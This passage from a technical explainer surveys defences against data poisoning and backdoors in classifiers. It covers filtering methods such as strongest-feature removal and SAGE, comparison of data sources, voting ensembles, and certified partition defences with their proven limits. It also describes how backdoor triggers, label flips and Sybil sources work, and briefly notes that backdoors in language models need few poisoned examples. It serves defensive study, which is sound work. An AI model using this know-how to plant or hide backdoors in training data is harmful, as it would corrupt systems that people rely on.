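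Classical methods for handling corrupted data avoid this problem by assuming that the clean data follows a known distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody knows such a distribution for photographs, so each filter relies on some other assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues point out how each of these can fail.

| What the defence assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate internal representations | An attack designed to keep them together |
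| The trigger is small or has a certain form | A larger natural object, such as the hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean data | Some clean-label attacks |

The argument rules out a filter that works on any data against any trigger. Detection can still work in practice because owners often know things that the dataset does not contain, such as who supplied an image, or that a yellow square has nothing to do with speed limits.

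Khaddaj and colleagues then choose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average margin (how strongly it favours the label) on an example with a certain feature when k other training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature in this sense, because each new picture of it helps the model considerably with the others, while grass is a weak one. For a backdoor to work, g must be low at k = 0 and high once all the poisoned examples are included, so the backdoor's strength must be large somewhere in between. They argue that if some other feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a filter would have no reason to flag the attacker's instead.

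To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated how much including each training example raised the margin on every other example. They then ran a search for groups of examples that strongly raised one another's margins, and removed the 10% of examples that appeared most often in such groups. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy on images with the trigger for four of their eight attacks.

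| Attack | Poisoning rate | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Mislabelled | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

The new filter did well on all eight attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points. A competing filter, based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help with clean data, scored slightly higher on six of the attacks but only 71.3% on the one in the last row. Few owners have enough compute for 100,000 training runs. In one experiment, half of the poisoned examples were enough to complete the backdoor, so adding more made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on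 random 30% subsets instead solved the problem. Because every dataset has a strongest feature, an owner who always removes the top 10% will discard good data when there is no attack.

### Starting from a few verified examples

The seven points at 10 got past the distance filter because they had moved the average it used. Checked examples give the owner a reference the attacker cannot shift. Many defences assume the owner has 100 to 1,000 clean examples, or even 20% of the training data, but checking that many is expensive and error-prone. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with altered pixels and correct labels. The same researchers found that five defences failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

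Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, needs far fewer verified examples but requires some of them to be poisoned. In the main tests it used 22 images, two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, turns each image into a list of numbers, so the suspect data has no influence on the comparison. For each unverified image i, SAGE then calculates a weighted share of poisoned examples among the verified ones:

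$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau \, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)} \, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau \, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here sim(i, j) is the similarity between image i and verified image j, g_j is 1 if j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5. With τ = 10, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all twenty clean ones scores about 0.85, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is only 0.7, it scores about 0.42 and SAGE keeps it.

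Against feature collision, gradient matching and an attack related to Zhu's, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and removed fewer than 510 clean ones. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Another filter, EPIC, limited gradient matching to a success rate of between 5% and 10%, but discarded about 40% of the training set.

Part of that improvement may not come from the filter. In the gradient-matching tests, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% after SAGE removed less than 2% of the images. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with Deep k-NN, which removed even fewer images. Removing so little data should not lower accuracy by 5 points, so the filtered networks may have differed from the unfiltered ones in some other way that also weakened the attack.

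SAGE did less well against clean-label backdoors. It cut one attack's success rate from 91% to 13%, but three others still worked 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet it found only about half of the poisoned images, though this reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The small set makes the filter more precise, because it can look for examples that resemble a known attack instead of everything unusual. The balance of the set also matters. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of evenly from all classes, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

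Finding the two poisoned examples takes the most work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an inspector who never makes a mistake has to check about 200 images to find two, and one who misses 86% of the poisoned images has to check about 1,400. Han and colleagues also did not test adaptive attacks. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that finding two would help little in finding the others, though this would probably make the attack somewhat less effective.

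### Tracing poisoned examples after an attack

Owners are in a better position once they notice an attack, because they can use the misclassified input t and the wrong label y′ the model gave it to look for the training examples responsible.

In the two-average classifier, the owner can leave out one training point at a time. Removing one of the two points at 30 moves the boundary back to about 6.4 and returns the item at 7 to B, which exposes the point. This stops working if the attacker adds more poisoned points than the attack needs. With 25 points at 6, removing any one of them leaves the boundary at about 7.1, and the item stays in A. But the owner can still measure how far each removal moves the boundary. Removing a poisoned point moves it down slightly, and removing a clean point at 0 moves it up.

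Retraining a large network once per example would take too long, so the owner has to estimate these effects. Khaddaj and colleagues' 100,000 networks provide such estimates, although they used them to detect poison and not to trace it. A cheaper estimate reverses the reasoning behind gradient matching. A training step on example i lowers the loss for the wrong answer when its gradient points the same way as the gradient for t with label y′. An owner who saved the weights θ_c at several moments c during training, along with the step sizes η_c, can add up

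$$I_i = \sum_{c} \eta_c \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_c; t, y') \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_c; x_i, y_i)$$

and inspect the examples with the highest totals. Some will be innocent, because ordinary members of class y′ that resemble t also push the model towards that answer. The owner can test the suspicion by removing the top group and retraining to see whether the error disappears. Any poisoned examples confirmed this way can then serve as the verified ones that SAGE needs, and a provenance record would show who else's data to check.

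Some examples will rank highest on the list whatever caused the error. If the attacker altered the input or the stored weights instead of the training data, none of the highest-ranked examples were tampered with, so it makes sense to compare the weights with a verified copy before attributing the error to anyone's data.

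## Whether more diverse data protects a classifier

A classifier's owner can filter out an attacker's examples, or leave them in and try to collect enough varied data that they have less effect. "Diverse data" can mean more clean examples, more independent suppliers, more variety within each class, or different data for each of several models that vote. An owner can have any one without the others, and they help against different attacks.

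### More clean examples

In the two-average classifier with ten clean points per class, an attacker needed two points at 30, labelled A, to get the item at 7 assigned to A. With n clean points in class A, k such points raise its average to 30k/(n + k), and the attack works once that average exceeds 4:

$$\frac{30k}{n+k} > 4, \quad \text{that is, when } k > \frac{4n}{26}$$

With 100 clean points per class, the attacker needs 16 points instead of 2, and with 1,000 clean points per class, the attacker needs 154. In every case, the attacker must supply at least 13.3% of the points labelled A.

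More clean data helps against an attacker who can supply only a fixed number of examples. It does not help if the attacker's share stays the same as the dataset grows, for instance because the owner collects ten times as much data from the same websites and the attacker still runs the same fraction of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) cites a result by Kearns and Li that if an attacker can alter each training example with probability α, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α), however large the training set. For α = 5%, that limit is about 5.3%.

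Diluting the poisoned examples with more data may do nothing to stop a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the number of poisoned examples needed may hardly grow with the training set. Souly and colleagues found this for language models, not classifiers. When an attack targets a small group, extra examples of that group make the attack harder, but extra examples of anything else do little.

### More independent sources

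An owner who knows who supplied each example can limit how much any one supplier contributes. Suppose ten suppliers each provide a tenth of the points labelled A. If one of them is malicious and puts all its points at 30, the average rises to 3 and the boundary to 6.5, so the item at 7 stays in B. Two malicious suppliers would move the boundary to 8, past the item at 7. The same limit would not stop a backdoor. Chen and colleagues' attack needed 57 images, and a supplier limited to a tenth of their 600,000 face images could still contribute 60,000.

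The owner can also compare suppliers with one another. Konstantinov and colleagues study a case with N sources that supply m examples each. The honest sources all draw from the same distribution, and the attacker can replace everything that fewer than half of the sources supply. The comparison uses a measure called discrepancy:

$$d(S_i, S_j) = \max_{h} \; \big| \, \text{err}_i(h) - \text{err}_j(h) \, \big|$$

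Here h ranges over all the classifiers that training could produce, and err_i(h) is the error rate of h on the data from source i. If a malicious source copies an honest one but swaps the two labels, a classifier that is right about every honest example is wrong about every malicious one, so the discrepancy is 1. The method then has three steps:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
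2. Keep a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold.
3. Train on everything the remaining sources supplied.

Because fewer than half of the sources are malicious, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source. Every classifier then makes about as many errors on its data as on honest data, so training on it cannot do much harm. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, with k honest sources and a malicious share α, the resulting classifier's error exceeds the best achievable error by roughly

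$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For ten sources of 10,000 examples each, two of them malicious, the formula gives 0.0055. An honest supplier who trained only on its own 10,000 examples would get 0.01, so it gains from pooling data even with attackers in the group.

Adding sources shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 sources, a fifth of them still malicious, the total is about 0.0024, and 0.002 of that comes from the second term. The paper proves that some remainder of this kind is unavoidable. While the malicious share stays constant, the error can approach the best achievable level only if each source supplies more data. The remainder does shrink if honest sources join and the number of malicious ones stays the same.

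These results depend on keeping the sources separate. Owners often merge all their data without keeping track of where it came from. For some tasks, an attacker who controls a fifth of the sources can then push the error above 3% at least one time in 20, regardless of the training method or the amount of data.

The guarantee covers the average error on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor barely affects. Suppose a source supplies 1,000 examples, five of which carry a trigger. Those five can change any classifier's error on that source by at most 0.5 percentage points. If a classifier has a 10% error rate, its error would typically differ by about a point between two honest sources of that size, so comparing sources would not reveal the five examples. The proof also ignores the computation required, and searching all possible classifiers for the largest difference is not practical for a large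 neural network.

The assumption that honest sources resemble one another is less likely to hold when the data is diverse in the everyday sense, as when hospitals in different countries treat different patients. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao for sources that agree on how to label an input but supply different kinds of input. In that case, a learner can find a good classifier for each source despite the attackers, but not a single good classifier for all of them.

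### Comparing sources with trusted data

An owner with a small trusted dataset does not need an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure each source's discrepancy d_i from the trusted data and choose how much influence a_i it gets by minimising

$$\sum_{i} a_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{a_i^2}{m_i}}, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1, \quad a_i \ge 0$$

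where m_i is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using as many examples as possible. Take the trusted dataset and one other source, each with 100 examples, and λ = 1. If the discrepancy is 0.02, the other source gets 43% of the influence. If it is 0.1 or more, the source gets none.

They tested this on reviews of 957 Amazon products. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews of one product, using 100 trusted reviews of it and 100 reviews of each of the others. A classifier trained on all the data had an average error of 31.2%, compared with 30.1% for one trained on only the trusted reviews. Choosing how much each source influenced training reduced the error to 28.9%. Nobody had tampered with the reviews, so the roughly 95,000 reviews of other products increased the error because they were less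 relevant.

A smaller experiment by Konstantinov and Lampert held the amount of data fixed and changed only its variety. The target was a book, and the other data always consisted of 100 reviews of each of ten products. As they replaced books among the ten with unrelated products such as USB drives and mobile apps, the classifier trained on the merged data got steadily worse. The experiment did not include an attack, but it shows that more variety can by itself make a classifier worse.

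In another set of tests, they divided animal photographs into one trusted group and 59 other groups of 500 images each, then corrupted some of the groups by shuffling labels, blurring pictures or making similar changes. With 50 of the 59 groups corrupted, their method clearly beat training on all the data in 468 of 510 comparisons and was never clearly worse. However, the corruptions were simple and affected whole groups. An attacker who knows about the comparison could mix a few poisoned examples into otherwise ordinary data, as in the backdoor example above.

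### When more sources make things worse

Each additional data source gives an attacker another opportunity to tamper with the training data. If each source independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 10% with ten sources and 99% with 500. This greatly increases the risk of a backdoor, which may need only a few examples from a single source. It makes little difference to attacks that need a large share of the data, because only a few of the 500 sources are likely to be compromised.

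An attacker can also pose as many sources, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If ten honest suppliers contribute to an open project and an attacker registers eleven accounts, the attacker controls the majority. Comparing the sources could then lead the owner to reject the honest ones. Limiting how much each account can contribute fails for the same reason. Data from someone who bought many of the lapsed domains that Carlini and colleagues studied would also appear to come from many unrelated websites.

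The owner therefore has to count something that is hard to fake, such as contracts with organisations whose identity they have checked. This excludes some honest contributors and the variety they would bring. Trusted reference data reduces the damage from false majorities, but the owner has to obtain and protect it.

### More examples of rare groups

Variety within a class matters most where the class has few examples. Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models*, describe an attack that divides the training data into clusters of similar inputs and flips just over half of the labels in the clusters where this takes the least effort. In a cluster of 21 examples that all belong to one class, 11 flips change the majority label, so a classifier that follows the majority gets all 21 wrong. They prove that the attack can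 cause up to two errors on the training data for each label it flips.

By this arithmetic, attacking a large cluster causes slightly more errors per flip, because 50 flips in a cluster of 99 cause 99 errors, while 50 flips spread over ten clusters of nine cause only 90. Tavallali and colleagues nevertheless conclude that small clusters are the most efficient targets. The advantage of small clusters is that an attacker who can flip only five labels can still take one over. This agrees with Jagielski and colleagues' finding that small groups take fewer poisoned examples to attack but are not necessarily more vulnerable for their size.

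Collecting more examples of a rare group makes that group harder to attack. If the owner increases a group from 51 examples to 501, the attacker has to flip 251 labels instead of 26. But an attacker who doesn't care which group is harmed can target the next-smallest one, so the owner has to add examples to all the small groups to raise the minimum number of flips an attack requires. An owner who worries about one group in particular, such as patients with a certain disease, can concentrate on that one.

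### Varying the examples artificially

Data augmentation creates variety without collecting anything. Besides cropping and mirroring images, some programs mix two training examples:

$$\tilde{x} = c\,x_i + (1-c)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = c\,y_i + (1-c)\,y_j$$

An even mix of a cat image and a dog image (c = 0.5) gets the label "half cat, half dog". Mixing a poisoned image with an ordinary one weakens both the trigger and the attacker's label.

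In the linear backdoor example, suppose the program always mixes poisoned examples evenly with ordinary inputs from classes other than the attacker's. The trigger has strength 0.5 in training, and the attacker's class has a probability of only 50% in the label. Raising the trigger's weight to 4 takes about 180 steps on poisoned examples instead of 50. Mixing slows the attack but does not prevent it, because the trigger at full strength still works once its weight is high enough. A real network also has to learn to detect the trigger, which may be harder at half strength.

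*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) concludes that modern augmentation methods weaken both backdoors and calculated poisoning attacks on networks trained from scratch, while preserving accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is a weaker result than "sanitizes" in the title suggests. An attacker may also be able to prepare for augmentation, as Geiping and colleagues did for random crops and flips.

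*Active Poisoning* (2024) tested augmentation on classifiers for brain signals, using four datasets with a 5% poisoning rate. Adding noise, rescaling signals, shifting frequencies and weakening channels gave no significant protection against backdoors in general. One reason may be that the models trained on both the altered signals and the original poisoned ones, so the network could still learn the trigger from the originals. It could not have done so if the altered versions had replaced them.

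*Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the augmentation step and urges developers to inspect any outside augmentation code they use. An audit of the stored dataset could miss such an attack, as it could miss the malicious training code described earlier.

Randomly varying the training data does little against evasion, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed in tests with randomly altered digits. Adversarial training also varies the data, but it works better because it uses the alterations that most mislead the current model. Adding images with different lighting and backgrounds may help a classifier cope with ordinary changes in both without making it much harder to fool with a calculated change.

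### Training several models on different data

An owner can also divide the training set among several models and combine their predictions by vote, so that a poisoned example directly affects only one model. The owner must then decide whether to spread suspicious examples evenly among the models or keep them together.

In *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023) spread similar training examples across several models. They train a linear SVM, give the highest risk score to the examples that determine its boundary, remove those examples, and repeat to find the next riskiest group. A program then divides the data so that similar examples, especially risky ones, go to different models. If an attacker flips the label of one risky example, its correctly labelled neighbours should be in the other models' training sets, and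 those models should outvote the one that learned the mistake.

They tested this on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 by relabelling some of the 1s as 7s. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Labels flipped | One network | 15 networks, random division | 15 networks, risky examples spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 3.3% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
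| 10% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| 25% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

Spreading the risky examples lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when there was no attack and helped most between 10% and 20%. At 25%, the results varied so much between runs that the differences mean little. At 30%, more than half of the 1s had the wrong label.

Mauri and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels in a malware dataset and measured how many test predictions stayed the same as after clean training. The share was 93.3% when the data was divided among five networks with the risky examples spread among them, 80.9% when it was divided at random, and 77.2% for a single network. They call this measure "certified accuracy", but it is an experimental result, whereas some other voting methods offer proven guarantees.

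The simulated attacker chose which labels to flip using the same risk scores that the defender used to divide the data, which favoured the defence. Mauri and colleagues argue that this strategy is sensible for an attacker who doesn't know the model, and flipping labels far from the boundary did little damage in their tests. But an attacker who ranked the examples differently might have flipped labels that the defender had spread less carefully.

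### Spreading or isolating the risk

A follow-up, *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller benefits. The researchers used two small datasets, Spambase (spam and legitimate emails) and Musk2 (molecules that do or do not smell of musk). They flipped between 2% and 11% of the training labels and measured recall, the share of spam or musk molecules that the classifier still recognised. To measure the best the approach could do, they first gave the defence a complete and accurate list of the poisoned examples.

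| Defence with perfect knowledge of the poison | Spambase | Musk2 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, poison left in | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| One model, poison deleted | 87.4% | 84.1% |
| Several models, poison spread evenly | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| Several models, all poison sent to one | 84.5% | 72.2% |

On Spambase, sending all the poisoned examples to one of the many models worked better than spreading them evenly. (The paper's discussion gives 71.3% for even spreading instead of 81.6%, which would make the difference larger.) Concentrating them in one model has nearly the same effect as deleting them, since that model has only one vote, and deleting them worked better still. On Musk2, dividing the data did more harm than the poison, because the whole training set contained only 1,525 examples and each model got too few.

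A real defender has to guess which examples are poisoned. On Spambase, Bena and colleagues' best method for guessing raised recall by an average of 2 percentage points over a single model, compared with 1.4 points for dividing the data without regard to risk. When 5% or fewer of the labels were flipped, their risk-based methods did slightly worse on average than a single model. They also set the thresholds for suspicion separately for each of their two attacks, although a real defender would not know which attack to expect.

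Isolating suspicious examples can sharply reduce recall if the test is too broad. When Bena and colleagues sent every example that failed at least one of three tests to a single model, recall fell by nearly 47 points, presumably because the remaining models lost many of the genuine examples they needed.

Neither paper tested whether models trained on different data resist transferred evasion attacks. Mauri and colleagues describe their method as "inherently robust to transfer attacks", but they tested it only against flipped labels. Earlier evidence gives little reason to expect such resistance, since Papernot and colleagues' attacks transferred even from a substitute model built from hand-drawn digits that the target had not trained on. Models trained on parts of the same dataset probably have more in common than the substitute and its target did.

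### How variety conflicts with filtering

Varied clean data makes poisoned examples harder to find. In the two-average classifier, the attacker had to use 21 poisoned points when a filter removed any point labelled A that was more than 6 from the trusted average. If some genuine A items are as far as 8 from that average, the owner has to raise the limit to 8 to keep them, and the attacker then needs only 11 poisoned points.

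More varied data can also hide poisoned examples from filters that look for a second group inside a class. In the earlier spectral signatures example, a class of 100 images had a background variance of 3, and up to three poisoned images could go undetected. If more varied photographs raise that variance to 6, up to six can go undetected. Real datasets do not always behave this way, as Tran and colleagues' merged class of pets showed, but variety did help to hide the poison in Severi and colleagues' malware data.

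*Like Oil and Water* (2025) argues that methods for making classifiers work well on small groups may conflict with defences against poisoning. A training program can help a neglected group by giving more influence to examples the model gets wrong, but these often include mislabelled poisoned examples. A filter that deletes the examples the model gets wrong can remove the neglected group along with the poison. Tavallali and colleagues' defence carries a similar risk, because it treats any example too far from the centre of its nearest cluster as malicious.

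Filtering out poisoned examples can also leave gaps in the training data. On Musk2, recall was 94% with clean training data. After the attack it averaged 79.3%, and deleting every poisoned example raised it only to 84.1%. Bena and colleagues explain that the attacks had concentrated on a few regions of the data, so removing the examples with flipped labels left the classifier with little training data there. To fill such a gap, an owner would have to correct the labels or collect new examples of the same kind from a source the attacker does not control.

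## Training methods that guarantee a limit on the damage

Koh and colleagues' attacks got past filters that had stopped every earlier attack, and any defence supported only by tests against known attacks can fail in the same way. Some training methods instead provide a certificate for each prediction, a proof that the prediction cannot change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented.

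The two-average classifier has a certificate of 0 for the item at 7, because one added point at 45 labelled A can change the answer. The owner can instead divide the training data into five parts, each with two A points that average 0 and two B points that average 10, then train a classifier on each part and take a vote. All five classifiers assign the item to B. An attacker can change any one classifier's answer with a single point labelled A (at 20, for instance), but that point is in only one part, so it changes only one vote. Two poisoned points still leave B ahead by three votes to two, so the certificate is 2.

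The guarantee from comparing data sources, described in the previous section, limits the average error over all inputs. A certificate guarantees that an attack up to a given size hasn't changed one particular prediction, which is more useful against targeted poisoning. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report how many test inputs are both classified correctly and certified against an attack of that size.

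An owner can also use a certificate when the data may already be poisoned. If the model's current votes give a certificate of nine and the attacker made at most nine changes, training on the original data would have produced the same answer. The owner needs another source, such as provenance records, to establish the maximum number of changes the attacker made.

### One part, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a method for neural networks. It has four steps:

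1. Compute a hash of each training example's content, divide it by k, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all k models on the input to be classified.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class with the lower number in the list of classes.

For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. Each example's assignment to a part must depend only on its own content. If the owner assigned examples to the parts in turn, one extra example at the start would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

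The proof is short. Suppose the attacker inserts or deletes m examples in total. Each belongs to one part, so at most m parts differ from what they would have been. Training on an unchanged part produces the same model, which casts the same vote, so at most m votes change. The most damaging change moves a vote from the leading class c to a rival class c′, which narrows the gap between them by 2. If the classes started with n_c and n_c′ votes, the gap after the attack is at least n_c − n_c′ − 2m. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

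$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where t_c′ is 1 if a tie between c and c′ would go to c′, and 0 if it would go to c. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose k = 50 and the leading class gets 32 votes, the runner-up gets 12, and the other six are scattered. Ten changes can at most tie the two classes at 22 votes each. The certificate is 10 if ties go to the leading class, but 9 if they go to the runner-up, because ten changes could then succeed.

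The proof holds regardless of what the poisoned examples look like or how the models learn. It assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote and every poisoned example falls in a different part.

Altering an image that is already in the training set can count as two changes, because its hash may change too, which would move it to a different part and affect two models. A certificate of 10 therefore covers ten added images but only five altered ones. Changing only the label counts as one change with Levine and Feizi's hash, because the pixel sum stays the same.

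### What the guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The fourth column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions against which the method certifies half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts (k) | Certified changes | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
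| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on only 1/k of the data. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 1,000 images, and the vote is right about 70% of the time. Ordinary networks in Han and colleagues' filtering tests reached about 95% on the same dataset. For most uses, the extra errors would harm the owner far more than a rare attack would.

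Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates, because k parts give k votes and the certificate can cover at most k/2 changes, but it leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, using 250 parts instead of 50 certifies fewer test images against small attacks but more against large ones. At 20 changes, it certifies 34% of test images, compared with 19% for 50 parts.

Training time is less of a problem. Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics card, or about a minute and a half each, and an owner can train them in parallel. But every later classification requires running all 50 models.

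### Finite Aggregation

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get larger certificates without giving each model less data. They divide the training set into kd small parts and train kd models, each on d parts. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example can still affect 1/k of the models.

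The gain comes from a less pessimistic count. In the original method, the proof has to assume that the poisoned example changes a vote for the leading class into a vote for the runner-up. Here each example reaches d models, and the owner can look at how those models vote. Some of them probably vote for the runner-up already, so the attacker gains nothing from controlling them. If a share p of the d models votes for the leading class and a share q for the runner-up, one poisoned example narrows the gap, measured as a share of all votes, by at most

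$$\frac{1 + p - q}{k}$$

The original method always has to allow for each poisoned example narrowing the gap between the top two classes by 2/k, which is 4 percentage points in the example with 50 parts. The leading class there had 64% of the votes and the runner-up 24%, a gap of 40 points. If every group of d models split in the same way, each poisoned example would narrow the gap by at most 2.8 points, and the certificate would rise from 10 to 14 poisoned examples. The actual gain is smaller because real groups vary, and the certificate has to hold even if the attacker picks the worst ones.

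On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Wang and colleagues certified 50.3% of test images against ten changes, compared with 46.4% for the original method. Clean accuracy stayed at about 70%. The CIFAR-10 result required 1,600 models instead of 50, which would take about 40 hours to train on one graphics card at Levine and Feizi's training speed. The largest improvement on any of the three datasets was 4.8 percentage points.

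Other methods train models on randomly chosen subsets of the training data. Their certificates hold only with high probability, and Wang and colleagues report that they are also smaller. On CIFAR-10, these methods certified less than 40% of test images against ten changes, with a 0.1% chance of error.

All these percentages treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could prepare a different set of poisoned examples for each one. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole test set has to use a single poisoned set. This made little difference in the one case Wang and colleagues calculated. With one change allowed, the original method with 50 parts certified 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images individually and guaranteed at least 68.8% accuracy on the whole test set.

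### How much poison any method could tolerate

A better method might certify hundreds of changes on CIFAR-10, or there might be a limit that no method can exceed. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose such a limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a certain input reliably, then no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows how the clean data is distributed and can both insert and remove examples.

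Intuitively, a learner needs about n examples to learn the task. If N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so a sample large enough to learn from is not reliably clean. For a training set of 50,000 and a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, the limit would be roughly 50 poisoned examples. Within the same dataset, the limit would be higher for inputs that are easier to learn.

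Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks, under mild conditions that exclude learners that ignore their data.

| Task | Clean examples needed | Share of the data that defeats any defence |
|---|---|---|
| Match k well-separated groups of inputs to k labels | At least of order k | Of order 1/k |
| Memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs | At least of order m | Of order 1/m |
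| Tell apart k classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds | At least of order k/Δ | Of order Δ/k |

In the last row, Δ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the input is almost equally close to the centres of two classes. The first row is the easiest to check. With k classes of N/k images each, an attacker can relabel half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats, which takes about N/k changes. Nothing in the data then shows which group is which. Jagielski and colleagues use the same reasoning for their impossibility result for small groups.

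They also prove, more generally, that if two possible sources of data differ by an amount δ, a learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing a fraction δ of the data on average. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it for photographs or neural networks, where nobody knows n.

If the conjecture is true, partitioning is already close to the best possible defence. With parts of n examples each, its certificate is roughly

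$$\frac{p - q}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{n}$$

where p and q are the vote shares of the two leading classes. For the earlier example this gives 0.2 × 50 = 10. The formula has the same N/n as the conjectured limit, so the remaining way to get a much larger certificate is to use models that learn from fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tried this with stronger data augmentation. The individual CIFAR-10 models then reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the traffic-sign models with a quarter to a third of it, so the owner could split the data into more parts. At similar accuracy, the number of certified changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. The proof still holds because the augmentation for each model uses only the images in its own part, although augmentation alone gives no guarantee.

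### When only the labels are in doubt

Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Levine and Feizi describe an earlier defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues that adapts randomised smoothing, a defence against evasion, to label flips by adding noise to the training labels instead of the input. In principle, the owner makes many copies of the training set, flips each label at random with a fixed probability, trains a model on each copy and takes a vote. A few deliberate flips can shift the vote only by a limited amount because they make little difference among so many random ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result of the vote without training all the models. Their method certified half of CIFAR-10's test images against 175 label flips.

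Levine and Feizi got further by partitioning only the labels. All the models share features learned from all the images without labels, and each model then trains on 1/k of the labels. With k = 1,000, this certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%. The guarantee holds only if the images are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds a trigger to them.

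Levine and Feizi's classifier for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST is an extreme case that fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture well. They first sorted the images into two groups by similarity, without using labels. They then needed the 13,007 training labels only to decide which group was which digit, and a single correct label is nearly enough for that. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified to withstand 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total.

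### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training that researchers developed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It limits how much any one example can affect the outcome, so it also limits poisoning. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. Training M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible outcomes,

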